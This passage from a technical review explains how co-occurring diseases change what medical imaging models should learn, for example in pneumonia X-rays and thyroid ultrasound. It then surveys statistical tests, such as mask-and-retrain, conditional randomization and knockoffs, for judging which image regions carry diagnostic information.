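Even when both diseases are fully visible, one can change how a model should interpret the sign of the other. For example, a model for pneumonia might measure the amount of shadow in the lungs and the size of the heart on an X-ray. Suppose both measurements have a variance of 1 among patients with pneumonia and among patients without it. On average, patients with pneumonia score higher on shadow by d1 = 1. They also score higher on heart size by d2 = 0.5, perhaps because people with heart disease catch pneumonia more often.

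Heart failure enlarges the heart and fills the lungs with fluid, which causes shadow. The more heart failure varies among a hospital's patients, the more strongly shadow and heart size are correlated. Let r be this correlation within each group, with the variances held fixed to isolate the effect of r.

The model's score is w1 × shadow + w2 × heart size. The best weights make the difference between the two groups' average scores as large as possible relative to the spread within each group:

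(w1 d1 + w2 d2)² / (w1² + w2² + 2r w1 w2)

Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations, up to a common scale that doesn't affect the ranking of patients:

w1 + r w2 = d1 and r w1 + w2 = d2

Solving them gives

w1 = (d1 − r d2) / (1 − r²) and w2 = (d2 − r d1) / (1 − r²)

| Correlation r | Weight of shadow | Weight of heart size | AUC of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
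| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | −0.83 | 0.79 |

The heart-size measurement is the same in all three rows and would give an AUC of 0.64 on its own. At r = 0.5, the extra shadow in pneumonia patients predicts a heart larger by 0.5, which matches the observed difference, so measuring the heart adds nothing. At r = 0.8, the shadow predicts a heart larger by 0.8, but the observed difference is still 0.5. A heart smaller than predicted therefore points towards pneumonia, and the weight on heart size becomes negative.

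Two patients illustrate the reversal. Both have a shadow 2 units above the average for people without pneumonia, but one has a heart of average size and the other's heart is 2 units larger. If half of all patients have pneumonia, the larger heart raises the probability of pneumonia from 80% to 91% at a hospital where r = 0. Where r = 0.8, it lowers the probability from 94% to 74%, because heart failure is a good alternative explanation for the shadow. Gogineni and colleagues note that radiologists likewise interpret an unclear shadow at the base of the lung differently when the heart is enlarged.

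The weights don't transfer well. The model from the r = 0 hospital would have an AUC of 0.73 at the r = 0.8 hospital, and the model from the r = 0.8 hospital would have 0.68 at the r = 0 hospital. A model that used only the shadow would have 0.76 at both, slightly worse than each hospital's own model but better than the model from the other hospital.

A model can rightly give weight to a finding that is unrelated to the disease. If d2 were 0, heart size would still get a weight of −2.2 at r = 0.8, because it would help the model subtract the shadow caused by heart failure. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so a model may need age to judge whether a reading is high for a given patient.

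Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed popular methods for explaining predictions in a similar two-feature model. Most of the methods assigned importance to the suppressor, and they don't distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut. If a heatmap for pneumonia highlights the heart, the network may be using heart disease as a stand-in for pneumonia, or it may be correctly discounting shadow due to heart disease.

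### Adding one disease to a normal X-ray

To find out how much networks use one disease as evidence for another, researchers would ideally compare the same patient with and without the first disease. Cooke and colleagues approximated this by editing images. Their tool, RoentMod, adds random noise to a real X-ray. An existing image generator, trained on MIMIC-CXR, then removes the noise in steps, while a short text prompt such as "edema" steers the result towards an X-ray that shows the requested finding. Too much noise would erase the patient's own anatomy and too little would leave the X-ray unchanged, so a radiologist compared settings on five images before the team chose one.

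A radiologist and a radiology resident then read 800 edited images and judged 93% realistic, although the set included no real X-rays for comparison. RoentMod reliably added six of the findings, with success rates ranging from 89% for pneumonia to 99% for hernia and lung mass. The team dropped emphysema and nodules, which RoentMod added less reliably.

RoentMod also made unrequested changes. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images prompted for oedema, which is medically plausible, but also in 35% to 50% of the images prompted for each of the other findings.

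The team tested four existing models on a normal X-ray from each patient and six edited versions of it, each with one added disease. They converted each predicted probability to a percentile among the model's predictions for the whole collection, then measured the median change from the original image to the edited one.

| Model | Training data | Effect of adding one disease |
|---|---|---|
| TorchXRayVision, all data | The four collections above | Strong changes for every finding after adding a mass, effusion, enlarged heart or oedema |
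| TorchXRayVision, NIH only | NIH | Weaker changes |
| ELIXR-B (Google) | MIMIC-CXR and private collections from India and Illinois | Changes for every finding, with the largest for pneumonia and oedema, at 58 to 75 points |
| Ark+ | Six public collections | The smallest changes overall, but a lung mass raised every other finding by 20 to 58 points |

A rise of 58 points would move a patient from the 20th percentile for pneumonia to the 78th. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models use the presence of almost any disease as a shortcut for predicting the others. The evidence partly supports this, since adding oedema changed the hernia predictions even though the two conditions have no obvious connection.

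However, the experiment probably overstates the problem. Some edited images did show an enlarged heart or oedema that the prompt hadn't mentioned, so models were right to report these findings. Some diseases also make others more likely, so a model that detects one should raise its probability for the others. Finally, percentiles measure rank. Only 0.3% of the NIH X-rays showed a hernia, so a patient could rise far in the ranking and still have a very low probability of one.

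### Whether training on edited images helped

Cooke and colleagues next trained their own network on X-rays from 20,000 NIH patients and 136,000 synthetic images. An image prompted for one disease often showed another, so they labelled the other findings with the rates their two readers had observed. An image prompted for oedema, for example, was labelled 92% likely to show an enlarged heart. The table gives AUCs for this network, the NIH-only model and Ark+. PadChest is an external test for all three.

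| Finding | NIH-only model, NIH | With synthetic images, NIH | NIH-only model, PadChest | With synthetic images, PadChest | Ark+, PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Oedema | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Pneumonia | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Hernia | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
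| Lung mass | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

The synthetic images seem to have helped, but mostly on the NIH's own patients. On PadChest, an external dataset, the AUC gain was 0.03 or less for every finding except hernia, and the AUC for lung mass fell slightly. On CheXpert, also external, the network beat the NIH-only model by 0.01 to 0.07 on all five available findings.

The reason for the gains is uncertain. The two largest internal gains were for oedema and hernia, the rarest of the six findings, with 268 and 191 examples among the NIH X-rays. The synthetic images added thousands more of each, which could improve detection without removing any shortcut. The study also compared the new network with an existing model from a software library, so it doesn't show how the new network would have performed without the synthetic images.

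When the team repeated the editing test, adding one disease had much less effect on the new network's other predictions. But the network now tended to underestimate a disease when another was present, which Cooke and colleagues call a slight "reverse" shortcut. They attribute it to adding only one disease to each synthetic image. These images taught the network a pattern of co-occurrence that no hospital has. They suggest adding several diseases to one image, or recalibrating the network during training.

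### Building co-occurrence into a model

Other researchers want models to use co-occurrence more, because it is real clinical information. *Learning Sparse Label Couplings for Multilabel Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2025) criticises standard classifiers for treating findings as independent once the image is known.

Gogineni and colleagues designed a network, C2A, that combines evidence across five findings. It divides the X-ray into a 7 × 7 grid and, for each finding, learns which squares matter most. Averaging the image features with those weights gives a summary, z, for each finding. The network then adds information from all the summaries to each one:

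z′(i) = z(i) + Σ over j of A(i, j) × W z(j)

W is a learned matrix that converts the summaries into a common form, and A(i, j) sets how much finding j contributes to finding i. The starting values of A come from how often findings occur together in the training data. The rate of atelectasis was 0.64 in X-rays with consolidation, 0.37 with effusion, 0.30 with oedema, 0.30 with an enlarged heart and, by definition, 1 with atelectasis itself. Dividing each rate by their total of 2.61 gives consolidation a share of 25% and effusion 14%. Training can then change these shares.

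On CheXpert, C2A had an average AUC of 0.895, against 0.887 for the best of four other designs. It scored 0.889 without the exchange between findings, and 0.891 with the exchange but random starting values. Co-occurrence therefore contributed about 0.006. The largest improvement over the best other design was for atelectasis, from 0.823 to 0.838, though another design reached 0.832 for that finding. Gogineni and colleagues suggest that context helps most where the image alone is ambiguous. That is plausible, but they tested C2A only on CheXpert, so it is unclear from this study whether the gain would hold at another hospital.

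### When the gain should survive a move

The oedema example indicates that a companion disease keeps its value as evidence if it is as common as before both among patients with the target disease and among those without it. A biological link between the diseases helps keep the first rate stable, but the second depends on which other patients the hospital treats. A model can therefore lose accuracy even if the link it learned is genuine.

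The gain is most likely to persist when a model moves between hospitals with similar patients, such as two general hospitals that scan people for the same reasons. If only the prevalence of the target disease differs, the usual correction is enough.

The gain should disappear when a model moves to another hospital if the link came from how the first hospital selects or describes its patients. Suppose a ward admits only people with pneumonia or heart failure. Any patient there who doesn't have heart failure must have pneumonia, so a healthy-looking heart is perfect evidence of pneumonia in that ward but not outside it. Links that come from radiologists' wording, such as a habit of mentioning two findings together, can disappear just as easily.

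C2A computes each score by adding a finding's own evidence to a contribution from the other findings. These two parts are not fully separate, because all the summaries come from the same image features, and the heatmap for oedema covered the heart as well as the lungs. Removing the contribution from other findings would therefore not necessarily remove the influence of an enlarged heart on the oedema score.

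### Thyroid nodules in an inflamed gland

The same effects occur outside the chest. In Hashimoto's thyroiditis, the immune system attacks the thyroid. Many patients also have thyroid nodules, and doctors have to work out which are cancerous. The inflammation changes how the tissue around a nodule looks on ultrasound, and it changes the thyroid's cells.

Şentürk, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *Hashimoto Thyroiditis Modifies the Association Between Nuclear Atypia and Malignancy*, studied 426 patients at one Turkish hospital whose biopsies had been inconclusive and who then had surgery. They examined nuclear atypia, an abnormal appearance of the cell nuclei under the microscope. It is not an imaging sign, but it shows clearly how another disease can change a sign's value:

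| Patients | Atypia in cancers | Atypia in benign nodules | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Hashimoto's (227) | 83.0% | 22.3% | 3.7 |
| With Hashimoto's (199) | 88.5% | 91.8% | 0.96 |
| All (426) | 85% | 58% | 1.5 |

Atypia was good evidence of cancer in patients without Hashimoto's but useless in those with it, because inflammation produces similar changes in benign nodules. A model that ignored Hashimoto's would learn a ratio of about 1.5, which is wrong for both groups. On ultrasound, irregular margins were more common in cancers than in benign nodules only among patients without Hashimoto's, while tiny calcium deposits indicated cancer in both groups. The researchers identified Hashimoto's from tissue removed during surgery, which doctors wouldn't have beforehand, and patients who had no operation may differ.

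Wu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Revolutionizing thyroid nodule diagnosis in Hashimoto's thyroiditis*, trained ultrasound models only on patients with the condition. They combined each of 11 neural network designs with predefined measurements of the nodule, such as shape and texture, using 277 patients for training and 120 for validation. The best model had an AUC of 0.91 in validation and 0.83 in about 1,200 patients at other Chinese hospitals. The other ten had AUCs of 0.70 to 0.90 in validation but only 0.57 to 0.61 at the other hospitals, including one that fell from 0.90 to 0.59.

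The patients' characteristics may explain this. In the training data, 43% of cancers and 24% of benign nodules had tiny calcium deposits. At the external hospitals the figures were 40% and 44%, so the deposits no longer distinguished cancers from benign nodules. The difference in the training data may have been chance, because there were only 41 benign nodules. The deposits strongly predicted cancer in Şentürk's patients with Hashimoto's but did not help predict it in Wu's external patients, so knowing that two cohorts share a second disease is not enough to predict which signs will work in both.

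Wu and colleagues had no comparison group without Hashimoto's, so their study can't show that the condition caused the fall. The review *Artificial intelligence in thyroid ultrasound* reports that most thyroid models lose accuracy at other centres.

Hou, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Using Deep Neural Network to Diagnose Thyroid Nodules on Ultrasound*, gave their network images of both the nodule and the surrounding tissue. This could allow the network to recognise inflammation and adjust how much weight it gives to the nodule's own signs. A heatmap that highlighted the surrounding tissue might then look like an error even though the network was using that tissue properly. But all 2,932 patients came from one Shanghai hospital, so whether the adjustment works elsewhere is untested.

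## Tests of which image regions carry diagnostic information

A heatmap can't show whether a network is right to use a region. Statisticians have developed tests for the narrower question of whether a region carries information about the diagnosis that the rest of the image doesn't provide. Unlike heatmaps, these tests limit how often researchers mistake an irrelevant region for an informative one.

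### Why heatmaps do not settle the matter

A heatmap should reflect what the network has learned, so it should change if researchers erase that learning. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests this by replacing the trained weights with random numbers, either throughout the network or one layer at a time, and redrawing the heatmap. For example, if a model's output is w1x1 + w2x2, its sensitivity to the two inputs is (w1, w2), so new weights give a new map. In a second check, researchers train the same network design on shuffled diagnoses and compare its maps with those of the original network.

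Guided backpropagation fails these checks. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) explains that the method's maps don't depend on the network's weights or on the training data. The same is true of Guided Grad-CAM, a related method. This may be why Böhle and colleagues got bright guided-backpropagation maps for both Alzheimer's patients and healthy controls.

However, the result of the check depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. Passing does not prove that a method's maps are accurate on medical scans, where nobody knows what the correct map looks like.

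A radiologist's outline is not a reliable ground truth for a heatmap. If the two disagree, the heatmap may misrepresent the network, the network may rely on a shortcut, or the radiologist may have left out an informative area. Even when they agree, the network may be using the wrong property of that region, as the glaucoma network did.

Heatmaps also come without an error rate. Researchers often treat every score above some cutoff as important, but *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (Sawaya, 2025) points out that this does not guarantee any limit on false findings. Some part of a heatmap will always be brightest, even in a scan of a healthy person. *DeepPINK* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2018) warns that very small random changes to an image can also move the highlighted area.

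Selective inference gives a p-value for the area that a heatmap highlights. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, took a brain scan without a tumour and compared the brightness of the highlighted area with the same area in a healthy person's scan. An ordinary test gave p = 0.00 because the network had selected the area for looking unusual. Their corrected test, which considers only hypothetical scans for which the heatmap would have highlighted the same area, gave p = 0.43. For a scan with a tumour, both tests gave 0.00. Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer*, extended the method to networks that use attention. For a tumour-free scan, the correction raised p from 0.000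 to 0.801. Both methods assume that the noise in the image follows a bell curve with known or separately estimated variance. They also test only whether the highlighted area differs in brightness from a reference scan or from the rest of the image, so a significant result doesn't show that the area helps with diagnosis.

### The null hypothesis

To test for diagnostic information, let Y be the diagnosis and S a region of the image, such as the left hippocampus. The null hypothesis is that Y is independent of S given the rest of the image:

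P(Y | whole image) = P(Y | image without S)

The null hypothesis is that someone who has seen the rest of the image learns nothing more about the diagnosis by looking at region S. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) calls a feature for which this is true "null". A small p-value is evidence that S is not null.

A region can differ between sick and healthy people and still be null. If a disease shrinks the hippocampus, a neighbouring structure whose size varies with that of the hippocampus will also tend to be smaller in patients, but its size may add no diagnostic information once the size of the hippocampus is known. Conversely, a region can be uninformative alone but informative in combination with others. Candès and colleagues give the example of two coin tosses and an outcome that occurs when exactly one coin lands heads. Neither coin alone helps to predict the outcome,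 but the two together determine it. Suppressor variables, such as heart size in the pneumonia model, behave similarly.

Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that a region is informative in the population that supplied the scans. It doesn't show that any particular network uses the region, or that the region contains a sign of the disease. A chest drain, for example, carries information about pneumothorax, so a good test should identify the area where drains appear. The tests below all train models to measure the information in the scans.

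Ordinary logistic regression gives a p-value for each measurement taken from a scan, but these p-values can be badly wrong. Candès and colleagues simulated 500 samples with 200 features and an outcome decided by coin flips. An irrelevant feature had a p-value below 5% in 17% of the simulations, rather than the expected 5%.

### Hiding a region and retraining

*Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner* (Dai, Shen and Pan, 2022) uses the fact that, under cross-entropy loss, the null hypothesis is true exactly when the best possible model without region S has the same average loss as the best possible model with it. The choice of loss matters because a region that raises some patients' estimated risk from 60% to 90% is informative under cross-entropy, but doesn't change any yes-or-no diagnosis made at a 50% threshold.

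Their one-split test has five steps:

1. Choose region S, and make a copy of every image in which S has one constant value.
2. Split the patients into a training set and a test set.
3. Train one network on the original training images and another on the masked ones.
4. For each test patient, subtract the masked network's loss from the full network's loss, and add a small random number.
5. Divide the average difference by its standard error, and use the bell curve to convert the result into a p-value.

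Suppose the test set has 400 patients and the differences have an average of −0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error is 0.3/√400 = 0.015, so the average is two standard errors below zero and p is about 0.023. A negative difference means the full network had the lower loss.

The network must be retrained on masked images, because one trained on complete images might do badly simply because it has never seen a blank rectangle. Retraining lets the network learn to do as well as it can without the masked region.

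The random numbers in step 4 keep the test from finding irrelevant regions significant too often. If a region is irrelevant, both networks approach the same ideal model as the training data grow, so their losses become nearly identical for every patient. The standard error of the difference then shrinks towards zero, and a small difference in how well the two networks trained can look significant. Dai and colleagues simulated an irrelevant region with a 5% limit on false findings. Without the added noise, the false-finding rate was 8.3% with 2,000 samples and 19.3% with 10,000. With the noise, it stayed between 5.3% and 6.1%. A second version, the two-split test, evaluates the two networks on separate halves of the test set and needs no noise, but it is less likely to detect a real effect.

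The researchers choose the amount of noise and the size of the test set by shuffling the contents of the region between patients, which makes the null hypothesis true. Of the settings they try, they use the smallest that keep the estimated rate of false findings at or below 5%.

The test assumes that both networks perform nearly as well as the best possible model. In a simulation where the networks were too small for the task, one version of the test produced false findings 14% of the time. Splitting the data also leaves fewer patients for each stage, and results vary with the split. The researchers therefore also ran a version that repeats the procedure over several random splits and combines the p-values.

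In a simple check comparing 14,251 images of handwritten 7s and 9s, the region where the two digits differ had a p-value of about 10⁻¹³, and two regions where they look alike had p-values of 0.17 and 0.33.

They then applied the tests to 5,863 chest X-rays labelled as pneumonia or normal, with a rectangle over each lung and a third between the lungs as a presumed null region:

| Test | Left lung | Null region | Right lung |
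|---|---|---|---|
| One-split | 0.026 | 0.995 | 0.021 |
| Two-split | 0.212 | 0.561 | 0.065 |
| Combined one-split | 0.041 | 0.635 | 0.075 |
| Combined two-split | 0.054 | 0.754 | 0.084 |

Dai and colleagues write that the combined one-split test rejects the null hypothesis for both lungs, but their table gives a p-value of 0.075 for the right lung, which is above the 5% limit. Only the single one-split test rejects it for both lungs, and neither of those results would be significant if the limit were corrected for testing three regions (0.05/3, or 0.017).

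The p-value of 0.995 for the null region means that the masked network did better than the full one by about 2.6 standard errors. Hiding part of an image can't add information, so the gap must come from chance or from differences in how well the two networks trained. Similar differences in the other direction would produce a falsely small p-value.

These are weak results for a disease that doctors diagnose by looking at the lungs. One likely reason is that each test hid only one lung, and the other lung still showed whether the patient had pneumonia.

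### Replacing a region with plausible values

Another approach keeps the image complete but replaces the region's real content with invented content that fits the rest. Candès and colleagues call their version the conditional randomization test. Suppose researchers have measured the volume of 116 brain regions in each patient and want to test the hippocampus. They first fit a model to the real data and record a measure of the hippocampus's importance, such as the size of its weight. Then they draw a new hippocampal volume for every patient at random, using the distribution of hippocampal volumes among people whose other regions are the same size. The draw ignores the diagnosis. They refit the model, record the importance again and repeat this K times. The p-value is

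p = (1 + number of invented versions at least as important as the real one) / (K + 1)

If the null hypothesis is true, the real volumes are another draw from the same distribution as the invented ones, so they are no more likely than any invented set to have the highest importance. The method works with any model and any measure of importance.

Shuffling hippocampal volumes between patients would be easier, but it would pair a large hippocampus with an otherwise shrunken brain. The real volumes would then stand out because they fit the rest of the brain, even if they did not help with diagnosis. In a simulation, Dai and colleagues found that shuffling tests gave far too many false findings for this reason.

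The conditional randomization test takes a great deal of computation. Dividing a 5% limit among 116 regions leaves 0.00043 per region, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of invented versions of a region's data. Each region therefore needs at least 2,319 invented versions, which means refitting the model about 269,000 times in total.

In *The Holdout Randomization Test*, Tansey, Veitch and colleagues (2018) avoid refitting by training one model and measuring its loss on held-out test patients. They then replace the hippocampal volumes in the test data with invented ones, measure the same model's loss again, and repeat. If the model does as well or better with invented volumes in 12 of 999 repetitions, p is 13/1,000, or 0.013. Running a trained model takes little time, so thousands of repetitions are practical.

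The test is valid even if the model is poor. Tansey and colleagues note that even a model chosen by an adversary would not raise the rate of false findings, although a poor model will miss informative regions. The test does require the right distribution for each region's volume given the others. If the volumes drawn from this distribution are unrealistic, the model may predict better from the real ones for that reason alone. The researchers therefore estimate the distribution several times from resampled data and weight the comparisons pessimistically, which makes false findings less likely.

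Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Tansey and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Shah and Peters that no useful test of this null hypothesis can work for every distribution of the data. With 116 volumes, researchers can feasibly model how each varies with the rest. With raw pixels, they would need to generate realistic lungs to fit the rest of a given chest, a step Dai and colleagues designed their test to avoid.

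### Knockoffs

Candès and colleagues preferred another method, model-X knockoffs, because it tests all the regions at once with a single fitted model. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the selected regions.

For each real measurement, researchers generate a fake one, its knockoff, without using the diagnosis. Swapping any set of measurements with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the measurements, real and fake, unchanged. The knockoff of the hippocampus measurement must therefore have the same correlation with the real amygdala measurement as the real hippocampus measurement does. As Romano, Sesia and Candès (2018) explain in *Deep Knockoffs*, giving each patient another patient's full set of measurements as knockoffs would not achieve this, because it would preserve the correlations among the fakes but not those between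 the fakes and the real measurements.

Researchers then fit a model to the real measurements and the knockoffs together, so 116 regions give 232 inputs. Each region's score W is the importance of the real measurement minus the importance of its knockoff. An informative region should have a large positive score. A null region is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. Researchers can therefore use the number of strongly negative scores to estimate how many strongly positive ones come from null regions.

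The filter selects every region whose score is at least t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies

(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) ≤ q

Here q is the chosen false discovery rate. Suppose that ten regions have the scores 5.1, 4.2, 3.9, 3.0, 2.6, 2.2, −0.8, 0.6, −0.4 and 0.3, and that q is 20%. Only the sizes of the scores need checking as thresholds:

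| Threshold t | Scores at or above t | Scores at or below −t | Estimated share of false findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 | 2 | 3/8 = 38% |
| 0.4 | 7 | 2 | 3/7 = 43% |
| 0.6 | 7 | 1 | 2/7 = 29% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 1 | 2/6 = 33% |
| 2.2 | 6 | 0 | 1/6 = 17% |

At a threshold of 2.2, the filter selects six regions. The 20% limit applies to the average over many repetitions of the study, so any single list may contain a larger share of false findings.

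Because of the 1 in the numerator, the estimated share is at least 1/k when k regions are selected, so at a 20% rate the filter must select at least five regions or none. If a disease affected only the left and right hippocampus, the filter couldn't report those two alone, however strong the evidence. At a 10% rate the minimum is ten, and the filter would select nothing in the example. Leaving out the 1 lowers the threshold in the example to 0.6 and adds a seventh region, but this version controls only a modified, weaker form of the false discovery rate.

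The guarantee holds for any relationship between the measurements and the diagnosis, but it requires the exact joint distribution of the measurements. In practice, researchers estimate this distribution, often as a multivariate bell curve. Romano and colleagues instead trained a neural network to generate knockoffs, adjusting it until swapping real and fake measurements changed the data's distribution as little as possible. These knockoffs are still approximate, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

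Strong correlations between regions also make knockoffs less able to detect the informative ones. In one standard construction, two regions with a correlation of 0.5 can have knockoffs that are uncorrelated with their originals. If the correlation is 0.9, each knockoff must have a correlation of 0.8 with its original. Each region is then hard to distinguish from its knockoff, so the scores of informative regions shrink towards zero.

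### Conditional permutation importance

Conditional permutation importance also replaces a region with plausible values, but it measures the size of the effect directly. The importance of a group of regions G is

ψ(G) = loss with plausible values for G − loss with the real values for G

G is a group of one or more image regions. To create plausible values for G, researchers predict it from the other regions and shuffle the prediction errors between patients.

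*Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction* (Paillard, Collas and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to search for informative groups of regions of any size. An algorithm joins the most similar regions into pairs, then joins pairs into larger groups, until one group contains everything. With 116 regions, this tree has 231 groups, counting single regions. The researchers divide the patients into ten parts and train the model ten times, each time leaving out one part for testing. They then calculate a p-value for each group from its ten importance estimates, using a t-test, which compares the estimates' average with their spread. They raise each group's p-value to at least that of every larger group that contains it, so a region counts as a finding only if all the groups above it do too.

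Multiplying these p-values by the number of regions limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of even one false finding. This is stricter than limiting the false discovery rate. The proof assumes that the model is close to the best possible one. Overlapping training sets make the ten estimates less independent than a t-test assumes, so the p-values may be somewhat too small.

Paillard and colleagues tested the method on MRI scans of 1,616 people in ADNI, of whom 760 were healthy, 529 had mild cognitive impairment and 327 had Alzheimer's disease. They measured average grey matter density in 116 regions and trained a support vector machine, a classifier that in its linear form uses a weighted sum of the measurements. Its AUC was 0.93 for distinguishing people with Alzheimer's from healthy people, 0.78 for Alzheimer's from mild impairment, and 0.74 for mild impairment from healthy people.

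For distinguishing Alzheimer's from mild impairment, the important regions included the hippocampi, the gyrus rectus at the base of the frontal lobe, the putamen and the thalamus, all of which earlier studies had linked to the disease. Another method, SAGE, which averages a region's contribution over many combinations of other regions, selected all of these and more. Paillard and colleagues think that many of the extra regions are merely correlated with informative ones, which is plausible, but there is no ground truth to confirm it. Agreement with earlier studies is only modest evidence, since several of them may also have used ADNI.

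The cost of each test depends mainly on how many models it needs. For 116 regions, before any tuning or repeats:

| Test | Models to train | What has to be accurate | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask and retrain | 117 | Both networks in each comparison | False findings per region |
| Conditional randomization | About 269,000 | Distribution of each region given the others | False findings per region |
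| Holdout randomization | 1 | Distribution of each region given the others | False findings per region |
| Knockoffs | 1, with 232 inputs | Joint distribution of all regions | Share of findings that are false |
| Hierarchical importance | 10 | The model and the distribution of each group given the others | Chance of any false finding |

### Why informative regions can fail the test

All of these tests have difficulty when regions carry the same information. Suppose the outcome is a weighted sum of two measurements with variance 1 and correlation r. Someone who knows the second measurement can predict part of the first, and the unpredictable part has variance 1 − r². Only this part can add anything, so the importance of the first measurement is proportional to 1 − r²:

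| Correlation r | Importance left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.84 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 2% |

When two regions have a correlation of 0.9, a linear model needs about five times as many patients to detect the same effect in one of them as it would if they were uncorrelated, because 1/(1 − 0.9²) is about 5.3. In the ADNI data, correlations between regions ranged from 0.32 to 0.94. The left and right caudate had a correlation of 0.84, and they were significant as a pair but not individually.

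Dai and colleagues found the same pattern in 11,709 photographs of faces with seven expressions. These are the p-values from their one-split test:

| Hidden region | p-value |
|---|---|
| Left eye | 0.158 |
| Right eye | 0.355 |
| Both eyes | 0.006 |
| Nose | 0.689 |
| Mouth | 0.001 |

The two eyes usually show the same expression, so hiding one makes little difference to recognizing it. A researcher who hid only one eye at a time would wrongly conclude that eyes are unimportant. For the same reason, it would be useful to hide both lungs at once in the pneumonia test, but Dai and colleagues did not report doing so.

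Neighbouring pixels are so alike that nearly every pixel adds almost no diagnostic information beyond the pixels around it, even inside a tumour. Tests therefore need to examine regions rather than single pixels. Larger regions make informative areas easier to detect, but a significant result doesn't show which part of the region matters.

Redundancy can also hide shortcuts. Zech and colleagues found that a chest X-ray reveals the hospital even without the corner that contains the metal letter, so a test of that corner could easily come out non-significant. A network trained on the complete images could still rely on the letter.

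Paillard and colleagues propose recovering some of the lost importance by dividing a group's importance between its halves when the group is important but neither half is. They tested this on brain-wave recordings from 1,234 people with their eyes open or closed, using 442 measurements, all correlated above 0.9 with one another. The unmodified method found no significant measurements. The modified one selected 55, and a model using only those 55 kept 96% of the full model's performance. The researchers have not proved that the modified method limits false findings.

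A region's importance depends on its correlations with other regions, so it can change when those correlations do. The left caudate might be significant in one cohort but not in another just because the left and right caudate are less alike in the first. Two separate lists of significant regions can differ for this reason or by chance, so comparing cohorts requires a test of the difference between them.

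### Knockoffs for deep networks

Knockoffs work with any model in principle, but early attempts with neural networks found very few relevant features. Lu and colleagues simulated 1,000 samples with 200 features, ten of which affected the outcome through a curved relationship. An ordinary network trained on the features and their knockoffs found none of the ten. DeepPINK, their modified network, found all ten, and about 4% of its selections were false, well below the 20% limit. Its first step pairs each feature with its knockoff and gives both equal starting weights, so that training compares the two directly.

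DeepPINK still has a weakness when features are strongly correlated, because the network's choice among them can be arbitrary. Developers often add a penalty to the loss that pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero. Zou and Tian (2026) point out in *GRIP2* that the strength of this penalty can determine which of several similar features the network keeps. GRIP2 therefore varies the strength and shape of the penalty many times during a single training run and records the size of each feature's weights after each change. Features that matter should keep large weights under most settings, whereas features that are merely correlated with them should do so only occasionally. A feature's score is the average size of its weights minus the average for its knockoff. The method worked well in simulations with high correlation and noise, and on HIV data it found known drug-resistance mutations.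 Zou and Tian did not test it on images.

*Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Shi and Xie, 2026) treats features as more important when it takes a larger penalty to shrink their weights to zero. The paper applies three versions of this method to a breast cancer dataset. The method requires retraining the network for many values of the penalty, which takes a lot of computation.

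Sawaya's method, which does not use knockoffs, measures how sensitive a trained network's output is to each feature and combines the results from separate parts of the data. For an irrelevant feature, the sensitivity nearly follows a bell curve centered on zero, so the method can estimate how many of its selections are false. The proof covers networks of any depth, and training need not reach the lowest possible loss. But it assumes a symmetry in the data that excludes some patterns of correlation between features, and data from brain regions are unlikely to have that symmetry. It also requires every feature to connect to every unit in the first layer, whereas in most image networks each first-layer unit connects only to a small patch of the image. Sawaya adds that a low false discovery rate alone is not enough, since a method that selects nothing has a rate of zero.

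The easiest way to apply these methods to scans would be to first reduce each scan to a table of measurements, as Paillard and colleagues did with grey matter density. The test would then miss any information the measurements leave out, such as tissue texture or lesion shape, even if a network trained on the full images relies on it.

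## Telling a real difference between cohorts from chance

If a region is significant in one cohort but not in another, that doesn't show that the disease affects it differently in the two groups of patients. Each test compares the region's importance with zero, not with its importance in the other cohort.

### Significant in one cohort but not in the other

Suppose researchers measure the importance of the hippocampus as the rise in a model's average loss when they replace its real measurements with plausible invented ones. They get 0.040 in cohort A and 0.020 in cohort B, each with a standard error of 0.015:

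| | Estimate | Standard error | Estimate ÷ standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort A | 0.040 | 0.015 | 2.67 | 0.008 |
| Cohort B | 0.020 | 0.015 | 1.33 | 0.18 |
| Difference | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.94 | 0.35 |

The errors of two independent estimates combine, so the standard error of their difference is √(0.015² + 0.015²), or 0.021. The hippocampus is significant in A and not in B, but if its true importance were the same in both cohorts, the estimates would still differ by at least this much about 35% of the time.

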